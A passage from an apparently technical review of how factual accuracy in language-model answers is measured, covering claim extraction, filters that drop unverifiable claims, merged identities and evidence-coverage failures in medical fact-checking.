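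To test how models handle shared names, Chiang and Lee collected 500 from Wikipedia, each belonging to about 4.6 people on average. The models had to write a biography using only five short Wikipedia passages, which were often about more than one person with the same name. They could also see the page titles, some of which included a description in brackets, such as "Swimmer".

The researchers then modified FActScore to check that the facts fit one person. Their D-FActScore first groups claims that an uninformed reader would take to be about the same individual. It links each group to the Wikipedia page that fits it best, and checks all the claims in the group against that page alone. If the claims form groups A₁ to A_N, with pages C₁ to C_N, the score is

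D-FActScore = (number of claims in each Aᵢ that Cᵢ supports, added over all groups) / (number of claims in the text)

A model-written biography of the British explorer John Hemming includes a school and a physics degree that belong to two other men of the same name. The biography has a FActScore of 100% but a D-FActScore of 71%.

Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways. They also counted how many people each text seemed to describe and how many it actually drew on:

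| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama often copied sentences from the passages, which kept its individual claims accurate, while Tulu was better at telling the people apart. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

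An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as human annotators did, and its scores for individual texts correlated at 0.75 with theirs. But it missed much of the problem. For Llama, the gap between FActScore and D-FActScore was 16.4 points with human annotators but only 8.9 with the automatic version. When the researchers ran the automatic version on all 500 names, the 70-billion-parameter Llama did less than one point better than the 13-billion one in the main setup, so using a larger model helped little.

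In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) found the same kind of error in question answering. They gave models documents about different people or things with the same name and asked questions such as where Michael Jordan was educated. The models of the time often gave ambiguous answers or merged facts about different Michael Jordans.

D-FActScore works well when each person has a separate page. On the open web, the scorer would first have to identify which pages describe the same person. Chiang and Lee suggest following links between profiles but leave the problem to future work. Their score also doesn't detect false causal links, as they acknowledge with the Mount Fuji example.

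### Recovering links that the extractor dropped

VeriFact, the evaluator built by Liu and colleagues, adds a repair step after extraction. It compares SAFE's claims with the response to find words that appear in none of them. Three language models classify whether these leftover words signal a relation in time or a contingency, such as a cause or condition. If any model detects one, VeriFact adds a claim that states the relation. It also completes claims that lack necessary context, including the lost conditions covered in the previous section.

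In one example, an answer about the price of gold uses the word "making" to connect a cause with its effect. SAFE's claims omit the connection, but VeriFact restores it.

Liu and colleagues compared the evaluators' claim lists on responses they chose because SAFE often failed on them. SAFE missed an average of 1.22 relations per response, while VeriFact missed 0.76. VeriFact's claims also covered 87.1% of the facts written by human annotators, compared with 77.5% for SAFE, and the share of claims with missing context fell from 56.7% to 22.5%. GPT-4o counted the missing relations and the claims with missing context, and it is also one of VeriFact's three judges, which may favour VeriFact. Another evaluator, VERIFY, missed only 0.51 relations per response, partly because it wrote fewer, longer claims.

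When annotators completed the incomplete claims by hand, 24.9% of the repaired claims got a different verdict. Fewer were supported and more were contradicted, so the missing context had made the responses look more accurate than they were. This is good evidence for repairing incomplete claims, but the test didn't measure the effect of recovering missing relations, because it changed only claims that SAFE had already extracted.

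VeriFact's search for leftover words also limits what it can recover. The search can detect words like "afterward" and "due to", but the factory passage has no such word. The repair step also doesn't look for lost contrasts between facts. Liu and colleagues considered comparisons at first, but decided that most of the important missing facts concerned time or contingency.

False alarms are also possible. A single model agreed only weakly with the human annotators, so Liu and colleagues accept a warning from any of the three models, which finds 85% of the missing facts that people identified. They regard false alarms as harmless because the rewritten claims can still be correct, but a model could also write a link that the response never stated. Even when a link is recovered correctly, the verifier still has to check it, with the same lack of evidence as in the Norris example.

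Liu and colleagues used VeriFact to score twelve models on FactRBench, a set of 1,096 prompts, with 649 from real conversations with language models and 447 from Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics. The benchmark includes reference facts for measuring what an answer leaves out, and saved web pages so that other researchers can check claims against the same evidence. Factual precision ranged from 63.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 83.3% for GPT-4o. These percentages combine all types of claim, so they don't show how many of the recovered relations were false.

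### Checking links from a prepared list

Another approach is to decide beforehand which links a good answer should contain. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) does this for GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, most taken with smart glasses. For each question, a language model and human annotators prepared a rubric, a list of what a complete answer should include. A rubric can include single facts, a *process*, whose steps must come in a certain order, and a *relationship*, which connects or contrasts two things.

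Fixed rules turn the rubric into separate checks for a judge model. A process gets one check for each step and another for the order of the required steps, so an answer that gives all the right steps in the wrong order can still lose points. If the process also has optional steps, the full sequence gets a further check. A relationship gets one check for the related thing and one for each aspect of the connection. The judge reads the whole answer, which avoids splitting it into unconnected claims.

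The order check ignores missing steps and passes if the steps that appear are in the right sequence. Taken literally, this rule would pass an answer with only one step, though the checks for individual steps would still penalise the omissions. The judge gives −2 when it decides that an answer contradicts a check, 0 for missing content and 1 for a full pass. An answer that reverses the sequence can therefore score lower than one that leaves it out.

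GAMUT's published totals don't show how often a model got an order or relationship wrong, because they combine facts, lists, processes and relationships. Processes appear in 17% of the questions and relationships in 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 14 models tested, scored 58.7% overall, and the judge found a contradiction in 4.1% of its checks. Claude Opus 4.8, as a second judge, produced the same ranking of models, with scores within 1.8 points of the first judge's. This agreement supports the overall scores more than the order checks, which make up a small part of them.

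GAMUT tests only the links listed in its rubrics, so it may miss a false causal link that nobody anticipated. Each new question also needs its own rubric, whereas an atomic-claim scorer can process any text. GAMUT is therefore better suited to benchmarks with fixed questions than to checking arbitrary answers.

### How often this happens in ordinary output

These studies do not measure how often false links occur in ordinary model output. Zheng, Lapata and Pan created their false stories deliberately. *SynClaimEval* (2025), a study of synthetic data for checking claims against long documents, also uses constructed errors, including claims with cause and effect reversed. Chiang and Lee studied errors that models made on their own, but chose names that were likely to cause confusion. Their results show that models do merge different people, though probably much less often when someone has an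 unusual name.

The annotation study that preceded VeriFact comes closest to ordinary use, because its 14 prompts came from real users of language models. Liu and colleagues collected answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 claims per answer and missed 1.24 relations of time or contingency. But the annotators counted these missed relations whether or not they were true.

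If one in ten of the lost relations were false, there would be about one unchecked false relation for every eight answers. The one-in-ten rate is assumed for illustration, and the count leaves out comparisons, merged identities and links implied by the order of sentences. To measure the true rate, annotators would have to list the links a reader would take from ordinary answers, including unstated ones, and check each against the sources.

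## Claims dropped as unverifiable or irrelevant

Suppose a chatbot tells a parent, "Give your six-month-old a spoonful of honey for the cough." This advice is dangerous because honey can cause botulism in babies under one. But VeriScore's extractor is instructed to skip advice, so it would probably extract no claim for the verifier to reject. The answer's factual precision would then depend only on its other sentences. This omission is intended, unlike the accidental loss of the word "only" when a sentence is split.

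### Two filters

Song and colleagues tell VeriScore's extractor to leave out personal experiences, hypotheticals, instructions, opinions, advice and fiction, and to write "No verifiable claim" if nothing remains. In one of their worked examples, a sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett and then speculates that NBA history might have been different if he had played elsewhere. The sample answer keeps the quotation and drops the speculation. VeriFastScore, the faster model by Rajendhran and colleagues, inherits this filter from its training data.

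SAFE filters claims later, by checking their relevance after rewriting them. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE's creators justified this step with the example of a model that mentions the Nile is in Egypt when asked about the Eiffel Tower. Song and colleagues never saw a response go off topic like that in their own experiments.

They did see the relevance check remove useful claims. When they ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts, the check removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims (about 13, or 6% of the total) were relevant. The others were tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or not claims at all. One of the relevant claims, that Castello Maniace in Sicily was built from 1232 to 1239, came from an answer to a question about beautifully decorated castles. Because the check removed this claim, an error in the dates would not have changed the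 score.

Five texts are too few for a reliable rate, but Wan and colleagues, who built FaStfact, found a similar case. An answer contrasted two types of knowledge, and SAFE's check removed the definition of one of them.

### The case for filtering first

Without a filter, a scorer has to rate every claim. SAFE's claim lists in the study by Song and colleagues included "3.2 is a number", "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "I am 1000% better". The first is trivially true and would raise the score. No search could settle the other two, so they would probably count as unsupported and lower it. A short story would lose points for events that were never presented as fact.

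*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) examined the 75 claims that FActScore's prompt extracted from three chatbot answers to patients' medical questions. Annotators judged only 14 of them valid. Many of the rest were too vague to check or described the conversation itself. An example of the second kind, taken from another answer, is "I spoke to your doctor".

The main evidence for VeriScore's filter is a study in which three annotators each compared its claim lists with SAFE's for 120 texts, ranging from Wikipedia articles to personal anecdotes and fiction. They preferred VeriScore's list in about 93% of the 360 judgments. Of the 26 judgments that favoured SAFE, 19 were hesitant. All three annotators agreed on 99 of the texts. To save time and money, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check, which might have removed some of the poor claims from its lists.

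The study summarises the annotators' task as choosing the list with the least unverifiable content. Its fuller description also mentions the most verifiable content, and the annotators' screen asked which list "better covers the verifiable content". Under each wording, the annotators compared two lists. They didn't write down every checkable claim in a text and count how many each list had missed. An annotator could reasonably prefer a short, clean list to a long one full of unverifiable content, even if the short list lacked several checkable claims. The study therefore shows that VeriScore's lists are cleaner, but not how many checkable claims they lose.

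Song and colleagues also report how many verifiable claims their extractor found per sentence in different kinds of text:

| Type of text | Claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Stories from creative-writing prompts | 0.03 |
| Everyday chatbot conversations | 0.92 |
| Simple explanations of a topic | 1.71 |
| Answers about history | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Continuations of recent non-fiction books | 2.31 |

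They take this spread as a sign that the extractor can tell verifiable from unverifiable content, and the extremes do look right. But a low ratio could mean either that a text has few checkable claims or that the extractor missed them. This ambiguity matters most for texts that mix facts with advice, such as everyday conversations.

### How a dropped error changes the score

Suppose a response contains 20 checkable claims. The filter keeps 10, of which 9 are supported, and drops the other 10, of which 5 are supported and 5 are wrong. The scorer reports 9/10 = 0.90, but the true share of supported claims is (9 + 5)/20 = 0.70.

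More generally, let k be the share of checkable claims that the filter keeps, Pₖ the accuracy of the kept claims, and P_d the accuracy of the dropped ones. If every verdict is right, the score is too high by

(1 − k) × (Pₖ − P_d)

In the example, this is 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.20. If the dropped claims were as accurate as the others, losing them would not change the expected score. A filter distorts the score most when models make more mistakes in the kinds of sentence it removes.

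F1@K may not reveal the problem either, because VeriScore sets K to the median number of extracted claims. If the extractor drops half the claims from every response, K falls from 20 to 10. The 9 supported claims then give a recall and an F1@K of 0.90, whereas with K at 20 they would give a recall of 0.45 and an F1@K of 0.60.

### What falls in the gap

Recommendations often rest on factual premises, which are sometimes explicit, as in the invented sentence "Keep potatoes in the fridge, because the cold stops them from turning sweet." This premise is false, since cold storage turns some of the potatoes' starch into sugar. A careful extractor could drop the advice and keep the reason. The honey example is harder because it never states its premise, that honey is safe for a six-month-old.

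Huang and colleagues deal with this by turning advice into statements. Their decomposer, also called MedScore, would ideally rewrite the honey sentence as "Honey is a suitable cough remedy for six-month-old babies", which a verifier can reject. In one of their real examples, someone asks for the quickest way to lose weight. The answer mentions starvation and laxatives, advises against them, and ends by saying that quick weight loss is never healthy. VeriScore extracted no claims from this answer, while MedScore extracted three, including "Quick weight loss is not healthy."

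*When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, also checks claims about how to manage a condition. Its extraction prompt separates claims about medicine from facts about the individual patient, which outside sources can't confirm. It also sets aside generic advice to see a doctor.

Claim extractors can also drop predictions and causal interpretations. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, an extractor that removes unverifiable parts of a sentence before splitting it into claims. From a sentence about threatened organisms, it keeps the threats, such as logging and mining, but drops the warning that some species may not survive without conservation. From another, it keeps the fact that Islamic calligraphy developed various styles but drops the explanation that these reflect the diversity of Islamic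 civilisation. A forecast can't be checked directly in advance, but it may depend on present facts, and historians can produce evidence for or against an explanation.

Extractors can also drop hedged claims. "This could revolutionize transplantation" is speculation, and Claimify drops it. But "Eating carrots may cure short-sightedness", a made-up example, is a false medical claim despite the word "may", and an extractor that treats every "may" or "could" as speculation would miss it. Vague claims can be dropped too. Claimify rejected a sentence saying that many archaeological discoveries this century have changed our understanding of human history, because the sentence named no discoveries.

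An evaluative sentence can also contain a factual claim. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotation guide counts "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of strong leadership" as factual because John may not be the CEO. An extractor that judges the sentence as a whole could drop the claim that he is. Scorers can also treat an evaluation as a factual claim. One of VeriFastScore's sample outputs includes the claim that the Magna Carta "is considered a pivotal moment" in Western history and marks it as supported. The phrase "is considered" turns the evaluation into a claim about what people think.

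### How many checkable claims disappear

Metropolitansky and Larson provide the best direct measurement. Three annotators labelled whether each of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot answers contained a factual claim. The researchers then ran several extractors with GPT-4o and counted a sentence as found if the extractor produced at least one claim from it.

| Extractor | Factual sentences found | Non-factual sentences skipped | Skipped sentences with a factual claim |
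|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% | 35.8% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% | 10.5% |

In every 100 sentences, about 63 contained a factual claim, and VeriScore extracted nothing from 20 of those. SAFE missed almost none, but it also wrote claims for nearly every sentence that had no factual content. (The researchers describe using its extraction and rewriting prompts and don't mention the relevance check.)

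The annotators were also told to exclude advice, opinion and speculation, so VeriScore's own rules should have allowed most of the sentences it dropped. A broader definition of "factual" therefore doesn't explain its losses. The comparison with Claimify is less reliable, because Claimify's developers wrote the annotation guide and one of them settled disagreements between annotators.

A finer test counted the verifiable pieces of information within sentences that each system's claims covered. VeriScore's claims covered 56.1%, compared with 87.4% for SAFE and 87.6% for Claimify. A language model identified the pieces and judged the coverage, and the researchers agreed with 97% of its coverage labels in a sample of 80 sentences. VeriScore's shortfall includes details lost by accident, so its filter isn't responsible for all of it.

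Wan and colleagues found smaller losses. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find checkable claims missing from VeriScore's lists. The missing claims equaled 9.5% to 18.7% of the number extracted, depending on which model wrote the responses. Gemini classified more than half of them as lost to relevance filtering, which is odd because VeriScore has no separate relevance check. The two studies used different texts and units, and a model shown an existing claim list may overlook what is missing from it. The human labels therefore give the better estimate of the losses, at least for Copilot's answers.

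The losses are probably larger in medical answers. Huang and colleagues took 300 answers that doctors had written on Reddit and had a language model expand them without changing the recommendations. VeriScore extracted 3.9 claims per answer, compared with 13.6 for MedScore, and found nothing to check in 44 of the answers. On short health answers by members of the public on Yahoo, it returned no claims for 54%, compared with 10% for MedScore. Some of these answers had nothing to extract. (One was just the word "powder.")

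MedScore extracts more claims than VeriScore, but a smaller share of them are valid. In the three chatbot answers that people checked by hand, 28 of MedScore's 39 claims were valid, compared with 9 of VeriScore's 10. MedScore still found about three times as many valid claims.

Huang and colleagues argue that VeriScore's short claim lists inflate its scores by reducing the denominator. But losing claims raises precision only if the lost claims are less accurate than the rest, and their results are mixed on this point. With GPT-4o as the verifier, the expanded doctors' answers scored 81.9% with VeriScore's claims and 70.5% with MedScore's, while the Yahoo answers scored 78.0% with VeriScore's and 81.7% with MedScore's. MedScore's invalid claims may account for some of the gap on the doctors' answers, since GPT-4o tends to mark such claims false. Each average also leaves out answers from which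 that method extracted no claims, and none of these scores directly measures the accuracy of the dropped claims.

### Whether people agree on what is verifiable

Some disagreement about which claims to drop is unavoidable. Song and colleagues admit that their definition of a verifiable claim "remains a working definition rather than a formal one". Huang and colleagues deliberately use a different definition, under which a suggestion can be verifiable but an account of what happened to a patient is not.

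Metropolitansky and Larson measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their annotators reached only 0.44 in the first practice round. After discussing their disagreements, they reached 0.54 in the second round, then 0.72 on the main set. For the 82% of sentences on which both annotators felt confident, alpha was 0.86. People can learn to apply a shared rule fairly consistently, but part of that agreement comes from training, and the remaining sentences are hard to classify even after it. A new team with a different guide might classify sentences differently.

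Automatic filters also make mistakes when the rule is narrower. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a sentence as verifiable only if someone could see or hear its content in the supplied video, audio or figures. The best model applied this rule with 84.2% balanced accuracy on 580 human-labelled sentences. The paper's evaluator, MuRGAT, discards sentences of reasoning, such as a conclusion that a statement is incorrect. A wrong conclusion drawn from correctly described evidence would therefore not lower the MuRGAT score.

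*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for long research reports written by AI agents, reports an F1 of 79% for identifying claims that need outside evidence. It calls this reliable, but if precision and recall were equal, the filter would miss about one such claim in five.

### Reporting what the filter removed

A scorer could report both its precision and its coverage, the share of checkable content that it checked. In the earlier example, this would be 0.90 precision at 50% coverage. A reader could then tell that the share of true claims is between 9/20 = 0.45, if all the dropped claims are false, and 19/20 = 0.95, if they are all true.

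*DEER* reports a different kind of coverage gap. Only 62.5% of the verifiable claims in its reports have an explicit citation, so a checker that relied on citations would miss the rest. *DEER* raises its estimated coverage to about 91% by tracing uncited claims back to related cited ones.

VeriScore's output can't supply the denominator because it doesn't list rejected claims. A count of the sentences marked "No verifiable claim" doesn't show how many of those labels are wrong. Claimify's output is slightly more informative because it labels sentences with no verifiable content separately from those too ambiguous to interpret. But Claimify drops an ambiguous sentence entirely, even if it contains a clear factual claim.

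Someone therefore has to check a sample of the dropped text. Suppose an auditor draws 100 checkable claims at random from those the filter dropped across a large benchmark, and finds that half are false. The margin of error on that half is about 10 percentage points. If the filter dropped half of all checkable claims, the dropped ones would have half the weight in the overall accuracy, so they would contribute only about 5 points to its margin of error. Checking a sample takes much less work than checking every dropped claim.

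Huang and colleagues instead include omissions in a single score when they grade claim lists on the Yahoo answers. They measure what share of the extracted claims come from passages that people had marked as containing causes, suggestions or information, and give −1 to any answer that has such a passage but no extracted claims. The penalty reduces VeriScore's average from 82.2% to 47.5%, but MedScore's only from 65.1% to 63.4%. The size of the penalty is arbitrary, and an extractor can avoid it by extracting one claim out of ten.

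MuRGAT multiplies the quality of a model's citations by the share of its verifiable sentences that have citations. This is fair because a model that leaves out a citation has failed at part of its task. Applying the same formula to VeriScore would give 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 in the earlier example, which treats every dropped claim as false. It would also lower a model's score for giving sound advice that the scorer skipped. Reporting coverage separately avoids penalizing the model for claims the scorer dropped.

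## Claims that the evidence source does not cover

After a claim has been split out and filtered, the scorer still needs evidence that confirms or contradicts it. Often the search returns pages about the right subject that do neither. VeriScore and FActScore then mark the claim as unsupported. Amatya and colleagues point out that this gives a true claim without evidence the same label as a false one.

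Poor evidence can also lead a scorer to mark a false claim as supported, for example when a page covers the same topic or repeats a common error. This raises the score, while marking true claims as unsupported lowers it, and a remedy for one mistake can make the other worse.

### What "unsupported" contains

Song and colleagues asked annotators to check 320 claims from model answers against up to ten search results each:

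| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive because the results don't settle some part | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive because the results conflict | 7 | 2.2% |

VeriScore would count 144 of these 320 claims as unsupported, but the search results contradicted only 9 of the 144 (6%). The other 135 could be true or false, so the number of true claims could be anywhere from 176 (55%) to 311 (97%), and VeriScore's score is the lower percentage.

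Some inconclusive claims were too vague to look up, such as one about a systematic review that didn't identify the review. For others, the search results left out part of the claim or didn't connect its parts. Song and colleagues later examined 40 claims from GPT-4o's answers that VeriScore had rejected, and found none that were directly contradicted. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. None of the results mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers.

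### When silence counts as evidence

FActScore measures how many of a text's claims are supported by a particular source that its users trust. Min and colleagues deliberately avoid calling a claim true or false in general, and readers misinterpret the score if they take it as the share of claims that are true.

A claim's absence from the source can still be evidence against it if the source would normally mention such a fact. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI. For seven of them, the annotators had to read the whole Wikipedia page, and they often inferred an error because the page lacked something it should have included. One claim listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's notable films, but her page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her, which is fairly good evidence against a notable role. The same reasoning is weaker for a claim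 that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, since a biography could easily leave that out.

In three more of the 30 cases, the annotators were wrong to reject the claim, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own page. For example, Zamfir Arbore did work for the newspaper *Românul*, whose page mentions him, but his own page omits the newspaper. FActScore's automatic version searches only the person's page, so it would miss this evidence too.

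A simple model shows how much the source matters. Let q be the share of claims that are true, c the share of true claims that the scorer finds support for, and a the share of false claims that it wrongly accepts. Then

P = qc + (1 − q)a

share of unsupported claims that are true = q(1 − c) / (1 − P)

Suppose that 90% of a text's claims are true and the scorer accepts no false ones. If it finds support for 90% of the true claims, precision is 0.81, and 47% of the unsupported claims are true. If it finds support for only 40% of the true claims in the same text, precision falls to 0.36, and 84% of the unsupported claims are true.

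This makes scores for obscure people hard to interpret. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training data to 16% for those mentioned least. Models probably know less about obscure people, so q falls. But obscure people also tend to have shorter Wikipedia pages, so c probably falls too, and the scores don't separate the two effects. PerplexityAI's score also fell by half, although it could search the web. Some of the facts it found may have been true but absent from Wikipedia.

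Coverage can also depend on language. FActScore checks claims against English Wikipedia, so it could reject a true claim about a Nigerian politician whose career appears mainly in Yoruba newspapers. *AfrIFact* (2026), which covers fact-checking in African languages, lets the model answer "not enough information" when a document is unrelated or insufficient. That option separates missing evidence from refutation but doesn't supply the missing source. The prompt also defines "refute" to include claims that are "inaccurate", so a model could reject a claim from memory even though the prompt tells it to use only the document.

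### The same biographies with different evidence

Amatya and colleagues tested the effect of the source directly. After scoring biographies with web search, they used the same verifier to check the same claims against each person's article in a 2023 copy of the English Wikipedia.

When the evidence source changed from the web to Wikipedia, the untrained model's average number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5, and its precision fell from 0.35 to 0.14. Precision also fell by about 0.20 for every training method that produced long answers. FactGRPO and FLAME scored below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, and FactGRPO's advantage with Wikipedia was statistically significant. A researcher could therefore reach a different conclusion about a training method just by changing the evidence source.

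Nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported also had web support, but Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported. The web results were not merely lenient. In an audit of 300 claims, two annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances among the claims on which they agreed. (They confirmed only 65% of its rejections, so some of its false rejections happen even with sufficient evidence.)

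Wikipedia may contain some of the claims that lost support. The researchers divided each article into 25-word passages and searched these for evidence, and the search could have missed relevant facts. The annotators confirmed 78% of the "unsupported" labels that were based on Wikipedia, but they saw at most ten passages per claim, so they would have missed the same facts.

### Errors that clinicians found in medical answers

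Counting missing evidence as an error would be less of a problem if claims without evidence were usually false. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a Johns Hopkins study, provides data for testing this. It uses MedExpert, a set of 540 medical questions and answers about mental health and pregnancy. Clinicians had marked factual errors in 224 of the set's roughly 10,200 sentences.

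The researchers split the answers into 27,751 claims with MedScore, the decomposer described earlier. For each claim, they retrieved ten passages from MEDIC, a collection of 30.3 million passages from medical papers, textbooks and the reference work StatPearls. A verifier then chose one of four labels:

- *Supported* if the relevant passages support the claim.
- *Refuted* if they directly contradict it.
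- *No Evidence* if they are irrelevant or insufficient.
- *Ambiguous* if some support it and others contradict it.

The clinicians had highlighted the false parts of each answer, and the researchers counted any sentence with a highlighted part as wrong. To compare the verifier's labels with these sentences, they had to decide which labels counted as an error. They flagged a sentence if any of its claims had one of those labels. With the strongest retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and GPT-5.4 as the verifier, the results on MedExpert were:

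| Labels counted as errors | Marked errors found (recall) | Flagged sentences with a marked error (precision) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 17.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Refuted or No Evidence | 33.9% | 3.2% | 5.9% |
| Any label except Supported | 45.1% | 3.0% | 5.7% |

(The precision values here are calculated from recall and F1.)

Only 2.2% of all sentences had a marked error, so flagging sentences at random would give a precision of about 2.2%. Counting No Evidence as an error flags about 1,670 more sentences, and only 38 of these (2.3%) had a marked error. A sentence without enough evidence was therefore about as likely to have a marked error as any other sentence.

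The clinicians' original labels were not very reliable. When five clinicians reviewed the sentences marked as wrong, 225 by their count, they kept 86 as factual errors. They removed the error label from 63 and reclassified most of the rest as omissions or general comments. The reviewers could see the verdicts and reasoning of six automatic verifiers, which may have influenced them.

Recall was higher on these 225 sentences, at 25.6%, 41.9% and 55.8% for the three ways of counting errors. But the result for missing evidence was the same. Of the 39 sentences with a refuted claim, 22 (56%) were wrong. Counting No Evidence as an error flagged 38 more sentences, of which 14 (37%) were wrong, about the same share as in the whole set (38%).

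Missing evidence doesn't explain most of the undetected errors here. GPT-5.4 marked every claim as Supported in 38 of the 86 incorrect sentences, so even a rule that flags a sentence when any claim isn't marked Supported would have missed them. In ten of the other 48, the problem it flagged wasn't the one the clinician found.

### Why curated tests are easier

Huang, Dai and colleagues ran the same system on four sets of medical claims with known evidence. They replaced each set's own small evidence collection with MEDIC, then compared document titles to estimate how much of the original evidence MEDIC contained.

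| Test set | Evidence titles found in MEDIC | Recall, Refuted only | Recall, any label except Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 90.1% | 81.4% | 97.0% |
| SciFact-Open | 81.5% | 78.7% | 98.9% |
| HealthVer | 41.7% | 37.5% | 74.6% |
| CovidFact | 14.1% | 33.7% | 76.3% |
| MedExpert | unknown | 17.0% | 45.1% |

The verifier refuted more of the false claims when MEDIC contained more of the original evidence. Four sets are too few to prove that coverage caused the difference, and the claims also came from different kinds of text, but the order is what one would expect if it did. For MedExpert, nobody knows which passages would settle each claim. Some claims may have none, because a model can invent a claim that no author has discussed.

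Even when the right passage exists, a search engine has to find it among millions of others. The passage may also state the fact in a different form from the claim. Huang, Dai and colleagues give the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, while the evidence gives the dose as 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The verifier has to assume a body weight and convert the dose. For other claims, it has to combine two passages or decide whether a result for one group of patients applies to another.

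The researchers also describe a tenfold drop in F1 on MedExpert compared with the other sets. F1 exaggerates the difference because it depends on how common errors are. About 68% of CovidFact's claims are false, so a scorer that rejected every claim would have an F1 of 81%, higher than this system's best of 78%. Recall doesn't depend directly on the share of false claims. The system refuted about 80% of the false claims in the two SciFact sets, compared with 17% of the original errors in MedExpert, or 26% of the 86 confirmed ones. The drop in recall is therefore about three- to fivefold.

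### What the searches returned

The researchers compared four retrievers on the reviewed sentences. MedCPT is a search model trained on medical text. RRF-2 combines MedCPT's results with those of a keyword search, and RRF-4 adds two more search models. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a general-purpose model.

To find out why searches failed, Huang, Dai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify 200 passages from each retriever on five aspects of quality. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 50. The table gives the share of passages that passed each test:

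| Aspect | Requirement | MedCPT | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Names the same drug, condition or procedure | 36.5% | 56.5% |
| Scope | Matches the patients, treatment and other limits in the claim | 7.5% | 27% |
| Trustworthiness | Comes from strong evidence, such as a guideline or large trial | 38% | 53.5% |
| Polarity | Directly affirms or contradicts the claim | 18.5% | 42% |
| Chunking | Keeps enough of the original text to make sense | 96.5% | 95.5% |
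| All five | | 2% | 14.5% |

RRF-2 reached 6% on all five, and RRF-4 reached 11%. These rates are less bad than they look because the verifier reads ten passages per claim. At 14.5%, it would receive one or two good passages per claim on average, though some claims may have several and others none.

Even the best retriever often returned passages that were on topic but neither supported nor contradicted the claim. One claim in the study was that a scan checks that the placenta isn't too low, "a condition known as placenta accreta". The correct term for a low placenta is placenta praevia. In placenta accreta, the placenta grows too deeply into the wall of the womb. One retrieved passage says that imaging is crucial for recognising placenta accreta. It mentions the scan and the condition but doesn't address the mistake, so a careless verifier could take it as support.

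Better retrieval mostly led the system to accept more claims. Replacing MedCPT with Qwen3 reduced the share of claims labelled No Evidence from 26.0% to 8.0%. Supported rose from 65.0% to 78.3%, but Refuted rose only from 5.0% to 7.1%. Many of the newly accepted claims may have been correct, but the system caught only 22 of the 86 confirmed errors with Qwen3, compared with 17 with MedCPT. None of the differences in recall between the four retrievers was statistically significant.

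Web search didn't help either. GPT-5.4 caught 22 errors with MEDIC, 15 with Google, 13 with Google Scholar and 13 with both combined. The four conditions differed significantly overall, but no pair did after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence is too weak to show that web search is worse than MEDIC, but it gives no sign that web search is better.

A web page can repeat an error that a scorer is meant to catch. In one example, a model's output stated that dizziness on standing is known as orthostatic hypotension. Orthostatic hypotension is a drop in blood pressure on standing, and dizziness is one of its possible symptoms. GPT-5.4 correctly refuted the claim when given passages from the medical collection. It accepted the claim when given Google results, partly because a UCLA Health page put "orthostatic hypotension" in brackets after "Feeling dizzy when standing up". Several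 other results defined the term correctly, but GPT-5.4 counted their mention of dizziness as further support.

### Six verifiers on the same evidence

The researchers then kept Qwen3 as the retriever and compared six verifiers. They also divided each verifier's explanation into six steps and listed the errors that could occur at each:

1. *Evidence selection:* it ignores relevant passages or relies on irrelevant ones.
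2. *Interpretation:* it misreads the claim or a passage.
3. *Inference:* it goes beyond the evidence, fails to reconcile conflicting passages or lacks the necessary clinical reasoning.
4. *Confidence:* it sounds more or less certain than the evidence justifies.
5. *Consistency:* its label contradicts its explanation.
6. *Grounding:* it uses information that isn't in the evidence.

Claude Opus 4.7 judged 281 explanations from each verifier. The last column below gives the share without an error at any step.

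| Verifier | Errors found | Precision | F1 | Sound explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.6% | 56.4% | 35.2% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.1% | 63.3% | 32.8% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 19.8% | 58.6% | 29.6% | 75% |
| MedGemma 27B | 16.3% | 56.0% | 25.2% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.1% | 53.8% | 14.1% | 67% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 34.9% | 54.5% | 42.6% | 64% |

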